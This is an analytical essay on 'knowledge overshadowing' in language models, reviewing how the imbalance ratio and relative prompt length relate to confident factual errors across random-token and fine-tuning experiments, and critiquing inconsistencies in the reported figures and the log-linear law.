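# Imbalance ratio and context length as causes of confident errors in language models

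## The error, the two suspected causes and how they are measured

Large language models sometimes write fluent but false statements. Researchers call these hallucinations and have traced them to many sources, including mistakes in the training text and questions about things it never covered. But a model can also get a fact wrong when its training text stated it correctly. One explanation is interference, in which the model answers a question about a rare fact with the answer to a common fact that has similar wording. Interference might be worse when the common fact appears many times more often in the training data than the rare one, or when their wording differs by only a word or so.

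A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. It usually does this by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1 and becomes large as the probability approaches 0. To write, the model picks a token from its distribution, appends it and repeats. This procedure never checks whether the text is true, but if every training text is true, a model that matches the texts perfectly will also complete them truthfully.

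*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two greetings as an example. In this example, many training texts continue "Happy New" with "Year", and a few continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Day" (Groundhog Day is a North American tradition on 2 February). A model that makes the error continues both with "Year". "Happy Groundhog Year" appears nowhere in the training data; the model has joined the beginning of one true text to the end of another. "Happy" is the shared context, and "New" and "Groundhog" are the distinguishing tokens.

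The same research group, based mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had named the error in July 2024. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines overshadowing as the case where a model makes nearly the same predictions from two conditions together as from one of them alone. In the greetings example, the model's predictions after "Happy Groundhog" are nearly the same as its predictions after "Happy" alone. The February 2025 paper turned this idea into the log-linear law, a quantitative claim about how the error rate grows.

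A lopsided ratio is a plausible cause of the error because it leaves a model little to gain from reading the distinguishing token. A predictor that cannot see that token, trained only on these two greetings, does best by giving "Year" a probability equal to that greeting's share of the data. Its average loss is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) when the two greetings are equally common, 0.45 with five "Year" texts to each "Day" text, and about 0.06 at a hundred to one. A model that reads the token could reduce the loss to zero at any ratio, but at a hundred to one this would lower the loss by only about 0.06.

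### The two ratios

The imbalance ratio, P, is the number of training examples of the dominant fact divided by the number for the rarer fact. P is 100 when the counts are 100 and 1, and also when they are 100,000 and 1,000, so P can be high even for a fact with many examples. Zhang and colleagues use this to distinguish overshadowing from the familiar difficulty that models have with rarely mentioned facts. On their account, a model can still replace a fact that has plenty of examples with a competing fact that has more.

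The training examples of a dominant fact are often different sentences that share a question and an answer, rather than one sentence repeated many times. In a location task with P = 5, the 2025 paper lists five separate training items, among them Leonardo Balada moving to Paris and Sylvano Bussotti learning jazz, all with the answer "Dubai". A sixth item, about a company moving its headquarters, has the answer "Istanbul". (The answers are artificial, so that the model cannot know them beforehand.) In the same paper's arithmetic task, however, the dominant examples are rewordings of a single inequality, such as "8 is less than 11". Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) adopt these definitions in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* and build their random-token data like the location task, with P different distinguishing tokens leading to one answer and a single distinguishing token leading to another.

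P sometimes counts how many different things lead to the same answer, and sometimes how often one thing is repeated in different words. These may have different effects. In the Dubai design, the descriptions vary while the answer stays the same, which encourages the model to treat the question itself as the cue for "Dubai". Outside constructed data, P is also harder to count because a fact can appear in any number of wordings. Zhang and colleagues leave the exact counting of real-world knowledge as an open problem.

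The relative length, L, compares the wording that two prompts share with the wording that separates them:

$$L = \frac{\text{length of shared context} + \text{length of distinguishing tokens}}{\text{length of distinguishing tokens}}$$

The lengths are in tokens. The worked example in the 2025 paper is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", to which a model might reply "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. The distinguishing token is "singer", and the other six words are the shared context. If every word is one token, L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7, though a real tokenizer may split some words. The distinguishing tokens may go anywhere in the shared context, so "singer" can be third in this prompt and "Groundhog" last in its own.

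Because L is a ratio, it rises when the shared text gets longer or the distinguishing part gets shorter. The paper's opening figure lengthens the shared text by adding a description of North Korea's political system and isolation. The prompt then has 18 words, but "singer" is still the only distinguishing one, so L rises from 7 to 18. The prompt "A famous pop singer in North Korea is" has two distinguishing words, so L is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. Deleting "pop" shortens the distinguishing part and raises L to 7. A long prompt can also have a low L. In the location task, the shared question, "Where was this event location?", has five words and the distinguishing description of the company's move has ten, so L, counted in words, is only 1.5.

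The singer example applies its definition loosely. The figure lists the training sentences that supposedly make Kim Jong Un dominant, but one of them, "North Korea praises Kim Jong Un", shares only "North Korea" with the prompt. On a strict count, the shared context would be two tokens long, and "A famous", "in" and "is" would belong to neither part. Random tokens avoid this problem because the experimenters write both prompts to a template. In ordinary language, L depends on someone's judgement of which words two facts share, and it gives "is" the same weight as "Korea".

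The 2024 paper used a slightly different measure, the length of the shared part divided by the length of the distinguishing part, which equals L − 1. A ratio of 10:1 in the 2024 paper therefore corresponds to L = 11 in the 2025 paper. The difference hardly matters for long prompts, but at 1:1, L is twice the 2024 ratio.

### Counting the errors

To measure overshadowing, a researcher gives a trained model both kinds of prompt and counts how often the dominant answer comes back. There are two rates to compute. The hallucination rate, HR, is the rate of the dominant answer on rare prompts, where it is wrong. The recall rate, RR, is the rate of the same answer on dominant prompts, where it is right. For the greetings,

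$$\mathrm{HR} = p(\text{Year} \mid \text{Happy Groundhog}), \qquad \mathrm{RR} = p(\text{Year} \mid \text{Happy New})$$

and the relative hallucination rate is their quotient:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{HR}}{\mathrm{RR}}$$

Huang and colleagues use the same quotient under another name, and compute it on 500 prompts of each kind after every pass through the training data. They divide by recall to account for the model's general performance and for noise. This is reasonable, because a model that has not yet learned to complete "Happy New" with "Year" will rarely complete "Happy Groundhog" with it, so a low HR would not show that the model distinguishes the two prompts.

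Because of this division, a model can have a higher R than another while making fewer errors. Suppose one model gives the dominant answer to 90 of 100 dominant prompts and to 45 of 100 rare ones. Its R is 0.45/0.90, or 50%. A weaker model gives the dominant answer to only 20 of the dominant prompts and to 18 of the rare ones. Its R is 0.18/0.20, or 90%, although it made fewer than half as many errors. R is best read as a measure of how little the distinguishing token affects the answer. When R is near 100%, changing the token makes almost no difference to how often the model answers "Year". HR itself measures how often users would meet the error.

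R also does not measure how the model answered the rest of the rare prompts. The first model did not give the dominant answer to 55 rare prompts. It may have answered some of these correctly and given a third answer, such as "Happy Groundhog Birthday", to others. So a fall in R does not by itself mean that the model has become more accurate on rare facts.

R does not measure confidence. The p in its definition is what the 2024 paper describes as an empirical probability, which is a frequency over a set of test prompts. If the model always outputs its most probable token, a "Year" with 51% probability and a "Year" with 99% each add one to the count. Confidence has to be measured in other ways, such as by the probability of the wrong answer or by how often the model repeats it when sampled several times.

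### Other errors that look the same

A wrong answer like "Happy Groundhog Year" could have several causes, the simplest being missing information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Those answers look like guesses, because they are spread over the calendar and no particular competing fact explains them. An overshadowing error instead produces one specific wrong answer, which someone who knows the training data can predict.

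The theory behind the birthday example also assumes that no fact can help or hinder another. Kalai and colleagues study arbitrary facts, whose answers are random and independent from one question to the next. They prove that the error rate of a well-calibrated model (roughly, one whose probabilities match real frequencies) is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday questions. Kalai and Vempala had derived a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. If overshadowing affects such facts, it needs another explanation.

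In practice, these errors are hard to tell from ignorance. The Istanbul item in the location task appears once in its training set, even if training passes over it many times. When the model answers "Dubai", it may have stored "Istanbul" and failed to retrieve it, or it may never have stored it and fallen back on the most common answer. R is the same in both cases. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way to distinguish the two in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They ask a model each question six times, taking its most probable answer once and sampling with some randomness the other five times. If the correct answer never appears, they treat the model as lacking the fact. If it appears every time, they treat the fact as known, then alter the surrounding prompt to see whether the model still answers correctly. The model answered wrongly in 4% to 24% of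 these cases, depending on the model, the question set and the kind of alteration.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly distinguishes facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but cannot recall. On its benchmark, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts, and the remaining recall failures fall disproportionately on rarely mentioned ones. Failed retrieval could therefore explain errors on rare facts in large models. This doesn't show that a dominant competitor blocks the retrieval, and a small model that has just been trained on a set of random tokens may well have failed to store them.

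False training data are easier to set aside. Large corpora contain errors, and models reproduce some of them; Kalai and colleagues file this under "garbage in, garbage out". Zhang and colleagues rule it out by construction, since no training example pairs the rare prompt with the dominant answer. ("True" in these experiments means consistent with the training set, given that the Dubai and Istanbul answers are themselves inventions.)

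Random sampling can also produce errors. Chat systems commonly draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, or with somewhat adjusted odds, to make the text more varied. A model that gives the right answer, "Day", 90% and "Year" 10% will then output "Year" about one time in ten, even though it ranks "Day" first. The 2024 paper lists this deliberate randomness among the separate causes of hallucination. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes it. Zhang and colleagues use greedy decoding as the baseline for their attempted remedies and still find wrong answers, so in those cases the model must have ranked a wrong token above the right one.

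## Training on random token sequences

Zhang and colleagues built training data from random tokens because both ratios are hard to measure in ordinary text. They drew every part of an example (the shared context, the distinguishing tokens and the answer) at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. The resulting strings mean nothing, but the researchers know how often each one occurs and which tokens any two share. The model also cannot have been trained on the strings before the experiment, so any link it makes between a prompt and an answer must come from the researchers' examples.

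The drawback of this control is that it removes clues a model could use in real text. A model that has read ordinary text may have some idea of what follows "Groundhog" from sentences that have nothing to do with greetings. With random tokens, a model can complete a rare prompt correctly only by memorizing it. I expect error rates to be higher on random tokens than on real facts with the same P and L.

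### Fine-tuning on random tokens

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models on strings of this kind. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from ordinary text. The models had between 160 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers used four imbalance ratios from 10:1 to 100:1, trained for 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and repeated each experiment five times. These are the relative hallucination rates, R, in percent, for six of the nine models:

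| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |

R rises at every step in all nine models. At 100:1, Llama-2-7B gave the dominant answer as often after rare prompts as after dominant ones, so the distinguishing tokens no longer affected how often that answer appeared. The reported spread between runs is below one percentage point, far too small to explain the rise.

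The rare prompts in this test come from the training data, so after 40 epochs a model has seen the correct continuation of each one 40 times. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would have an R of zero at any ratio, so a high R means that training ended before the model had learned the exceptions. More epochs or larger parameter updates might have lowered R, so its value at the end of training is not necessarily permanent.

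The length experiment used the same kind of data. Zhang and colleagues made the shared context 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 times as long as the distinguishing part, which corresponds to L = 2, 11, 26, 51 and 101. R rose as the shared context got longer. The curves were flatter for larger models, which already made many errors with short contexts. R can hardly go above 100%, so a flat curve near 100% doesn't show that length has stopped mattering.

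L may also be less exact here for Llama-2 and Mistral. The researchers drew the tokens from the vocabulary of the Pythia models, but Llama-2 and Mistral use other tokenizers. If those models received the strings as text, one Pythia token could have become several tokens, and the shared and distinguishing parts might not have grown by the same factor.

### Training from scratch and the log-linear law

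In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues report training models from scratch, starting from random parameters, so that the models would know nothing except the random strings. They varied one factor at a time. For the imbalance ratio they used P = 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100, and for relative length L = 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100. Whichever of the two was not under study stayed at 5:1. By the definition of L, a value of 1 means that the prompts share no context at all, so this setting should work as a baseline in which the two facts have little reason to interfere. (The appendix lists only the six lengths from 2:1 upwards.)

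They summarize the results in three equations, where S is the number of parameters in the model:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

Together these equations are the log-linear law. The constants α, β and γ are slopes. Going from 5:1 to 10:1 is as large a step on a logarithmic scale as going from 50:1 to 100:1, so the law predicts that each step adds α log 2 to R. Each constant with a subscript c is the value at which its line crosses zero, so the predicted R is 0 when P = P_c. All of these constants depend on the conditions of the experiment. For example, α and P_c come from data with L at 5, and the equations do not predict R when P and L change together.

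The 2024 figures allow a rough check of the straight line, although they come from fine-tuned models. Averaged over all nine models, R is 63.8% at 10:1, 81.7% at 25:1, 93.0% at 50:1 and 96.2% at 100:1. A line through the first two averages rises by about 13.5 points each time P doubles and crosses zero at P_c ≈ 0.4. It predicts 95% at 50:1, which is close, and 109% at 100:1, which is too high. The last doubling added only 3 points. So a logarithm can describe the middle of the range, but the curve has to flatten as R nears its ceiling.

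The law must also fail at the other end, because the equation gives a negative R below P_c and no model can make a negative number of errors. I think it is safer to treat the law as a summary of the tested ranges than to extrapolate it to an imbalance of a million to one.

### Ratio or number of examples

P is supposed to measure relative frequency, whatever the absolute counts, but the dataset sizes show that the experiments did not test this. For each natural-language task in the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues built ten sets of examples at each of six ratios. Their example of a 2:1 set has two dominant samples and one rare sample. If every set has one rare sample, one set at each ratio gives a total of 2 + 5 + 10 + 25 + 50 + 100 = 192 dominant samples and 6 rare ones. Ten sets at each ratio give 10 × (192 + 6) = 1,980 samples, exactly the size they report for every task. They describe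 building the random-token sets in the same way, but with 100 sets at each ratio.

The rare fact therefore appears once at every ratio, and P is the number of dominant samples. Because the rare fact's count never changes, the rise in R cannot be due to fewer examples of it. Adding dominant samples makes the model worse at a fact whose own sample stays in the training set, which is good evidence that the two facts interfere with each other.

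But the design cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the sample counts. It lacks a comparison between 100 dominant samples with 1 rare one and 1,000 dominant samples with 10 rare ones, where P is 100 in both sets. If only the ratio matters, R should be the same. If ten samples are enough for a model to learn a fact almost regardless of the number of dominant samples, R should be much lower in the larger set. A set with 100 dominant and 10 rare samples would also help, because it has as many dominant samples as the 100:1 set and the same ratio as the 10:1 set.

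The answer would affect how many examples of a rare fact to include in training data. If the ratio causes the errors, a fact whose competitor appears a million times needs thousands of examples to prevent them, whereas a few more examples might be enough if the errors depend on the rare fact's own count.

The comparison would have to specify whether the ten rare samples are one string repeated ten times or ten different distinguishing tokens that lead to the same answer. Repeating one string ten times per epoch for 40 epochs shows it to the model 400 times, the same number as in 400 epochs with one copy each, so repetition mixes the number of examples with the amount of training. The 1,000:10 set is also about ten times as large, so training on it for the same number of epochs takes about ten times as many parameter updates.

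A similar problem may affect L. If the distinguishing part has the same length in every set, L can only rise when the shared context gets longer, which also lengthens the whole prompt. Since the researchers computed the loss over entire sentences, the answer then makes up a smaller part of what the model is trained to predict. To separate relative from absolute length, one could compare 9 shared tokens and 1 distinguishing token with 90 shared and 10 distinguishing, since L is 10 in both cases.

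Every overshadowed fact in these experiments has a single training sample, so the experiments do not support the claim by Zhang and colleagues that even non-rare knowledge can be overshadowed. The claim may well be true, but testing it would require something like the 1,000:10 set.

Some indirect evidence suggests that absolute frequency matters. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph et al., 2025) compared models of different sizes and architectures trained on the same corpus, and labelled facts by how often they appeared in it. Most of the models did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones, as we would expect if almost any model can learn a fact from enough examples. However, a fact that is frequent in a real corpus is also less likely to have a competitor a hundred times more frequent, so this comparison does not separate the two explanations either.

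### Figures that do not agree

Some of the numbers conflict. In the 2024 paper, the main table of random-token results gives Phi-2 an R of 99.0% at 100:1. A later table, which compares remedies for the error, gives 47.8% for the same model, ratio and kind of data before any remedy. The whole row differs:

| Phi-2 on random tokens | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results (%) | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 |
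| Baseline in the comparison of remedies (%) | 37.6 | 40.1 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

The figures for Llama-2-7B at 10:1 also differ between the two tables, but by less (78.5% in one and 56.3% in the other). Pythia-1B averages 78.4% in the main results and 35.1% in a table on predicting the errors.

The lower figures may be HR, before the division by recall that gives R. Phi-2 would then have recalled the dominant answer about half the time (47.8/99.0 is 48%, and the other ratios are between 45% and 52%), which is plausible for a model that has not finished learning its training data. But the tables agree exactly on a natural-language task about the dates of events, so this explanation would require perfect recall on that task. The researchers may instead have used different data or settings for the two tables.

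R rises with the imbalance ratio in both versions, but by different amounts. Phi-2's rate rises by 26.5 points between 10:1 and 100:1 in the main results but by only 10.2 points in the other table, which would mean a much smaller α.

Zhang and colleagues' study (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2025) has conflicting figures for the size of its random-token data. The preprint gives 19.6 million tokens in the text but 1.96 million in a table, and another table gives 11,800 samples. A hundred sets at each of the six ratios would need 100 × 198 = 19,800 samples. If the researchers built these separately for each of six lengths, as one passage in the appendix suggests, the total would be 118,800, which becomes 11,800 if one 8 is left out.

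The token counts fit this guess fairly well. The larger figures, 19.6 million tokens over 118,800 samples, give 165 tokens per sample, which is exactly the average across the six lengths for prompts with five distinguishing tokens and a five-token answer. The smaller figures, 1.96 million tokens over 11,800 samples, give 166, so they are also consistent with each other, but the larger ones at least match the construction the paper describes. If the larger figures are correct, the data also contained every combination of P and L, although the paper reports the effect of only one at a time.

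It is also not fully clear whether these models were trained from scratch. The main text says they were, but the appendix lists settings for fine-tuning, almost word for word those of the 2024 paper, with 40 epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, is normal here for fine-tuning but low for a model that starts from random parameters. The appendix also gives the computing time needed to "fine-tune" Llama-2-7B on the synthetic data. If the models started from their pretrained parameters, the 2025 experiment would be closer to a repeat of the 2024 one than it appears.

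Even the larger token count, 19.6 million, is tiny compared with pretraining corpora, which now run to trillions of tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters that has seen only these random tokens has learned no language. Researchers can use it to study how memorized strings compete, but they need a different kind of experiment to test whether facts compete in the same way in a model that has learned grammar and has many other ways to reach an answer.

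### Frequency in contradictory mathematics

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) separately supports the general role of frequency. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on worked math problems, some solved correctly and some incorrectly. In one version of the experiment the errors were coherent, meaning that the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured a model's preference by comparing the per-token probabilities it assigned to a correct and a false solution of the same problem.

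When both systems were equally common, the models had no clear preference for the truth. In the corpus where every problem appeared once with each solution, the correct one received 46.7% to 49.3% of the two solutions' combined probability, counting only pairs of equal length. When Krestnikov changed the mix to 40% correct and 60% false solutions, the model preferred the false system in 72% of pairs. With 20% correct and 80% false, it did so in 90%.

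As defined in the overshadowing experiments, these are imbalance ratios of only 1.5 and 4. The minority was not rare, since a fifth of the solutions followed the correct rules. So a model can favor the system with more examples even when the other also has many. This gives the claim about non-rare knowledge some support that the random-token experiments do not provide.

The majority seems to have this effect only when its examples share a single answer. In another experiment, Krestnikov paired each correct solution with four different random errors, so that only one solution in five was correct. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability shared by all the solutions that the error generator could produce, well above the 20% that its frequency would predict. When the correct solution was compared with one error at a time, the model favored the correct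 one in 76.3% of pairs. This is partly because each of the four errors occurred once, as often as the correct solution, so none was dominant. Examples should therefore count towards P only if they lead to the same answer, as they do in the random-token data.

Krestnikov withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper because they relied on comparing the correct solution with one error out of many, which automatically favours the correct solution. The 72% and 90% figures do not have this flaw, because a coherent rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.

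Krestnikov's experiments differ importantly from overshadowing because the models were trained on contradictory solutions to the same kinds of problem, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which system applied. Following the majority is then a sensible guess. In "Happy Groundhog", the distinguishing token determines the answer, and the model errs by ignoring it. A closer test would put a marker before each problem to show which rules the solution will follow, keep the proportions at 20 to 80, and measure how often the model still uses the majority's rules after the minority's marker. Lengthening the problem text without changing the marker would also test the effect of L.

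## Fine-tuning on natural-language tasks

Experiments on real sentences are closer to ordinary use than experiments on random tokens, but harder to control, because the model may have learned the answer before the experiment. If the rare fact were that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a model would probably get it right no matter how many other examples had London as the answer.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts. For most of their tasks, they used COUNTERFACT, a dataset of false statements that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for research on editing the facts stored in a model. One of its statements is that the opera singer Jan Peerce performed jazz at festivals. Zhang and colleagues turned this into the question "Where did Jan Peerce perform?" with the answer "festivals", and they questioned the trained models in the same format. So the tests measure whether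 a model can repeat a pairing from its training, not whether it can use the fact in other ways.

### The seven tasks

The four tasks in the 2024 study cover the dates of events, their locations, people's genders and negated questions. The 2025 study adds logical reasoning, comparisons of numbers and proverbs with altered endings. The studies print only one example of the time task and none of the gender task, so the other entries in those two rows are illustrations.

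| Task | Common example → answer | Rare example → answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Rickard Macleod conducted groundbreaking research in psychology → 2028 | A museum reopened in Lyon → 2031 |
| Location | CBS decided to revive the Million Second Quiz → New York City | HBO acquired the rights to The Loner → Barcelona |
| Gender | Alex repairs clocks → female | Sam restores paintings → non-binary |
| Negation | Who is a renowned physicist until 20? → Karen Thompson | Who is not a renowned physicist until 20? → Jessica Hernandez |
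| Logic | A was before B, B was before C; which was earlier? → A | A was after B, B was after C; which was earlier? → C |
| Arithmetic | 8 < 11, in various wordings | 9.8 > 9.11, in various wordings |
| Proverbs | Write the proverb ends in "Words": Action speaks louder than → Words | Write the proverb ends in "Thoughts": Action speaks louder than → Thoughts |

Prior knowledge affects some of these tasks more than others. The dates are random and all in the future, so a model cannot have read about the events. Some locations are arbitrary, such as "Dubai" for a composer's move to Paris, but in another published example, about a building project near the Pyramids of Giza, the answer is "Cairo", which a model could work out from ordinary knowledge. CBS, in the table above, has its headquarters in New York City. In the gender task, a model that has read ordinary text will associate many names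 and occupations with men or women, and may be unlikely to answer "non-binary" regardless of the fine-tuning data.

The arithmetic and proverb tasks do not depend on invented facts. The number 9.8 is greater than 9.11. The usual ending of the proverb is common in ordinary text, so at a nominal ratio of 5:1, a model has seen "words" far more than five times as often as "thoughts". The proverbs come from MemoTrap, a dataset that Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu released in 2023 to test whether models follow an instruction that conflicts with a memorized phrase.

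In the proverb task the prompt contains the correct answer, and in the logic task the answer follows from the stated order of events. A model could solve both without remembering the rare example, so failure to store a fact does not alone explain errors on these tasks, as it might in the location task.

### Error rates by ratio

In the 2024 study, R rose with the imbalance ratio in every task. These are the rates, in percent, for two of the five models:

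| Task | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Time | Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 43.0 | 55.2 | 59.4 |
| Location | Llama-2-7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Location | Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 |
| Gender | Llama-2-7B | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Gender | Mistral-7B | 50.6 | 55.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| Negation | Llama-2-7B | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
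| Negation | Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 88.3 |

Most of these rates are well below those for random tokens. At 10:1, Llama-2-7B had an R of 78.5% on random tokens and 45.7% on the time task; at 100:1, the rates were 100% and 70.5%. Real sentences may be easier to tell apart, but the prompts also differ in length and structure, so the comparison is rough.

The effect of the ratio varies a lot between tasks. A tenfold increase in P added 24.8 points to Llama-2-7B's rate on time but only 10.3 points on negation. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, went from 28.8% to 76.0% on location but only from 46.2% to 53.1% on gender. One possible reason for the smaller increase on gender is that the task has very few possible answers. A model that has forgotten the rare fact and guesses among three genders will pick the dominant one a third of the time, while a guess among all cities will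 rarely be "Dubai".

Some curves also deviate from the log-linear law. A logarithmic line through Llama-2-7B's first two rates on the time task predicts 57.5% at 100:1, which is 13 points too low. On random tokens, the same method overestimated the nine models' average rate at 100:1. The law is therefore an approximation for both kinds of data, and its predictions can be too high or too low.

### Why negation starts high

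Llama-2-7B's error rate on negation at 10:1 is higher than its error rate on time at 100:1. One likely reason is the wording. The two negation prompts are identical except for "not", so the rare prompt has seven shared words and one distinguishing word, and L, counted in words, is 8. The time prompt about Macleod has a five-word question and a seven-word description, so its L is 1.7. If length matters, we should expect more errors on negation.

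Models also tend to neglect negation regardless of the fine-tuning data, as Zhang and colleagues point out when they introduce the task. With invented names, a model can't have learned the answers beforehand, but it still handles "not" the same way. If it initially responds only weakly to the word, it has to use the rare examples to learn that the word matters in this task.

Imbalance may then account for only a small part of the error rate. If the slope between 10:1 and 100:1 also held at lower ratios, Llama-2-7B's R with equal numbers of both kinds of example would be about 62% on the negation task and 21% on the time task. The law probably fails outside the tested range, so these extrapolations can't replace an experiment at 1:1.

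That experiment would be useful because R can be high without any imbalance. Suppose a model has seen both negation prompts equally often, ignores "not", and answers "Karen Thompson" to half the questions of each kind. Its HR and RR are both 50%, so its R is 100%.

### What the location task tests

The five "Dubai" examples in the published location sample mostly describe unrelated events, such as a composer learning jazz and a survey that places Pidgeon Island in Asia. The "Istanbul" example describes Majorette, a toy-car maker, moving from Paris to London.

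The six examples share only the question, so the whole event description distinguishes them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe a model that gives the dominant location whatever the event. Such a model has learned that the answer to this question is usually "Dubai", which is correct for five of the six examples and would be correct for 100 of 101 at a ratio of 100:1. This error differs from missing one word in a long shared text, and resembles the familiar problem of classifiers that over-predict the largest category in their training data.

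*PretrainRL* (2026) describes a similar structure in pretraining data, where two facts share a relation but have different subjects and answers, and one may appear hundreds of times as often as the other. It argues that training on such data encourages a shortcut to the popular answer, which would explain why models keep giving that answer even when the prompt emphasizes the rarer fact's subject.

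A small change would turn the location sample into a test of length. The five Dubai examples could all describe Majorette moving from Paris to a city other than London, such as Lisbon or Madrid. The rare prompt would then have fourteen shared words and one distinguishing word, so L would rise from 1.5 to 15 while P stayed at 5. If R rose sharply, the wording would be the likely cause.

It would also help to ask the trained model about events that were not in its training data. If it answered "Dubai" to these as often as to the Majorette question, the Istanbul example would have had no measurable effect. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) makes a comparison of this kind by fine-tuning a model on biographies of invented people and then measuring the loss on the attributes of people the model has never seen. If this loss is higher than that of a predictor with no knowledge of the person,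 the model is putting too much probability on wrong values. But the comparison does not measure how the error changes with the frequency of one competing answer.

The researchers built ten sets of location data at each ratio, but they also do not say whether they trained a separate model on each set. If they trained one model on several sets with different dominant cities, it could no longer infer Dubai from the question alone and would have to use something in the description to choose a city.

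The time and gender tasks have the same basic structure as the location task. The negation and logic tasks are closer to tests of length. In the logic task, "after" replaces "before" in a prompt that also describes the events. For the proverb task, L depends on which published wording we use. The prompts in the table above differ in one word out of ten, so L is 10. In the paper's appendix, the common example begins "The famous quote is" and the rare one begins "Write a quote that ends in thoughts". These share only five of the rare prompt's eleven words, so L falls to about 1.8. The arithmetic task is hard to classify because 8 and 11 appear in both comparisons, but as parts of different numbers.

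A high L in a task doesn't by itself show that length causes the errors. To show that, the researchers would have to change L within the task and hold P constant.

### Predicting errors from random tokens

In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues used all seven tasks to test whether the log-linear law can predict errors. They fitted its lines to results from random tokens, then used them to predict R for models fine-tuned on natural language. They scored the predictions with this measure:

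$$\text{relative prediction error} = \frac{|\text{predicted rate} - \text{actual rate}|}{\text{actual rate}}$$

The average relative error in the study was 8.0%. For example, if the actual rate is 50% and the line predicts 54%, the relative error is 4/50, or 8%. The study's result is the best evidence that the law applies beyond random tokens, since the researchers did not fit the lines to the natural-language results.

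Whether an error of 8.0% is low depends on how much the rates vary. For Llama-2-7B's 2024 rates on negation, a prediction of 79% whatever the ratio, chosen with hindsight, has an average relative error of only 4.9%. On the time task, where the rates rise more steeply, a constant prediction of 55% has an average error of 14.5%. To show that the law adds something, the researchers would need to compare it with a simple baseline like this on each task.

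The result is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 figures. If we use Llama-2-7B's 2024 random-token rates to predict its natural-language rates at the same ratios, the average relative error is 62% on time and 15% on negation. The 2025 experiments must have produced lower rates on random tokens, higher rates on natural language, or both. The 2025 paper plots these rates without listing them, so it is difficult to tell what changed.

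The number of test prompts may also be a problem. With ten sets at each ratio and one rare example per set, a task has only ten rare training prompts per ratio. If the true error rate is 50%, chance alone will typically move the rate observed on ten prompts by about 16 points. An average gap of 4 points would be surprisingly small, so the researchers may have used additional test prompts or pooled results across models before calculating the error.

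The prediction errors were slightly larger for P and L than for model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the invented facts still contain expressions similar to those in pretraining text, which would slightly distort the estimates of P and L but not affect model size. This is plausible, given examples like "Cairo" and the proverbs, but they did not test it.

The settings for L could be another source of error. Zhang and colleagues report using an L of 5 when they varied P. With Majorette's ten-word description, that would require forty words of shared text, but the shared question has only five. The six imbalance ratios also account for all 1,980 samples in each task, so it is unclear which natural-language data they used to vary L.

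### Errors from learning new facts

Fine-tuning on invented facts may cause errors even without a dominant competitor. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) link errors after training on new knowledge with disrupted attention to key entities, such as the person or company in a question. When they reintroduced a small amount of known material late in training, attention to these entities recovered and the errors became much less common.

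This could affect the location results, because a model that attends less to "Majorette" relies more on the shared question. The number of invented facts also grows with P, from 11 in a 10:1 set to 101 in a 100:1 set, so some of the rise in R could come from the additional facts rather than from their shared answer. Researchers could check this by giving each added event its own city, which would keep the number of facts the same but remove the majority answer. They could then compare how often the model still answers "Istanbul" for Majorette.

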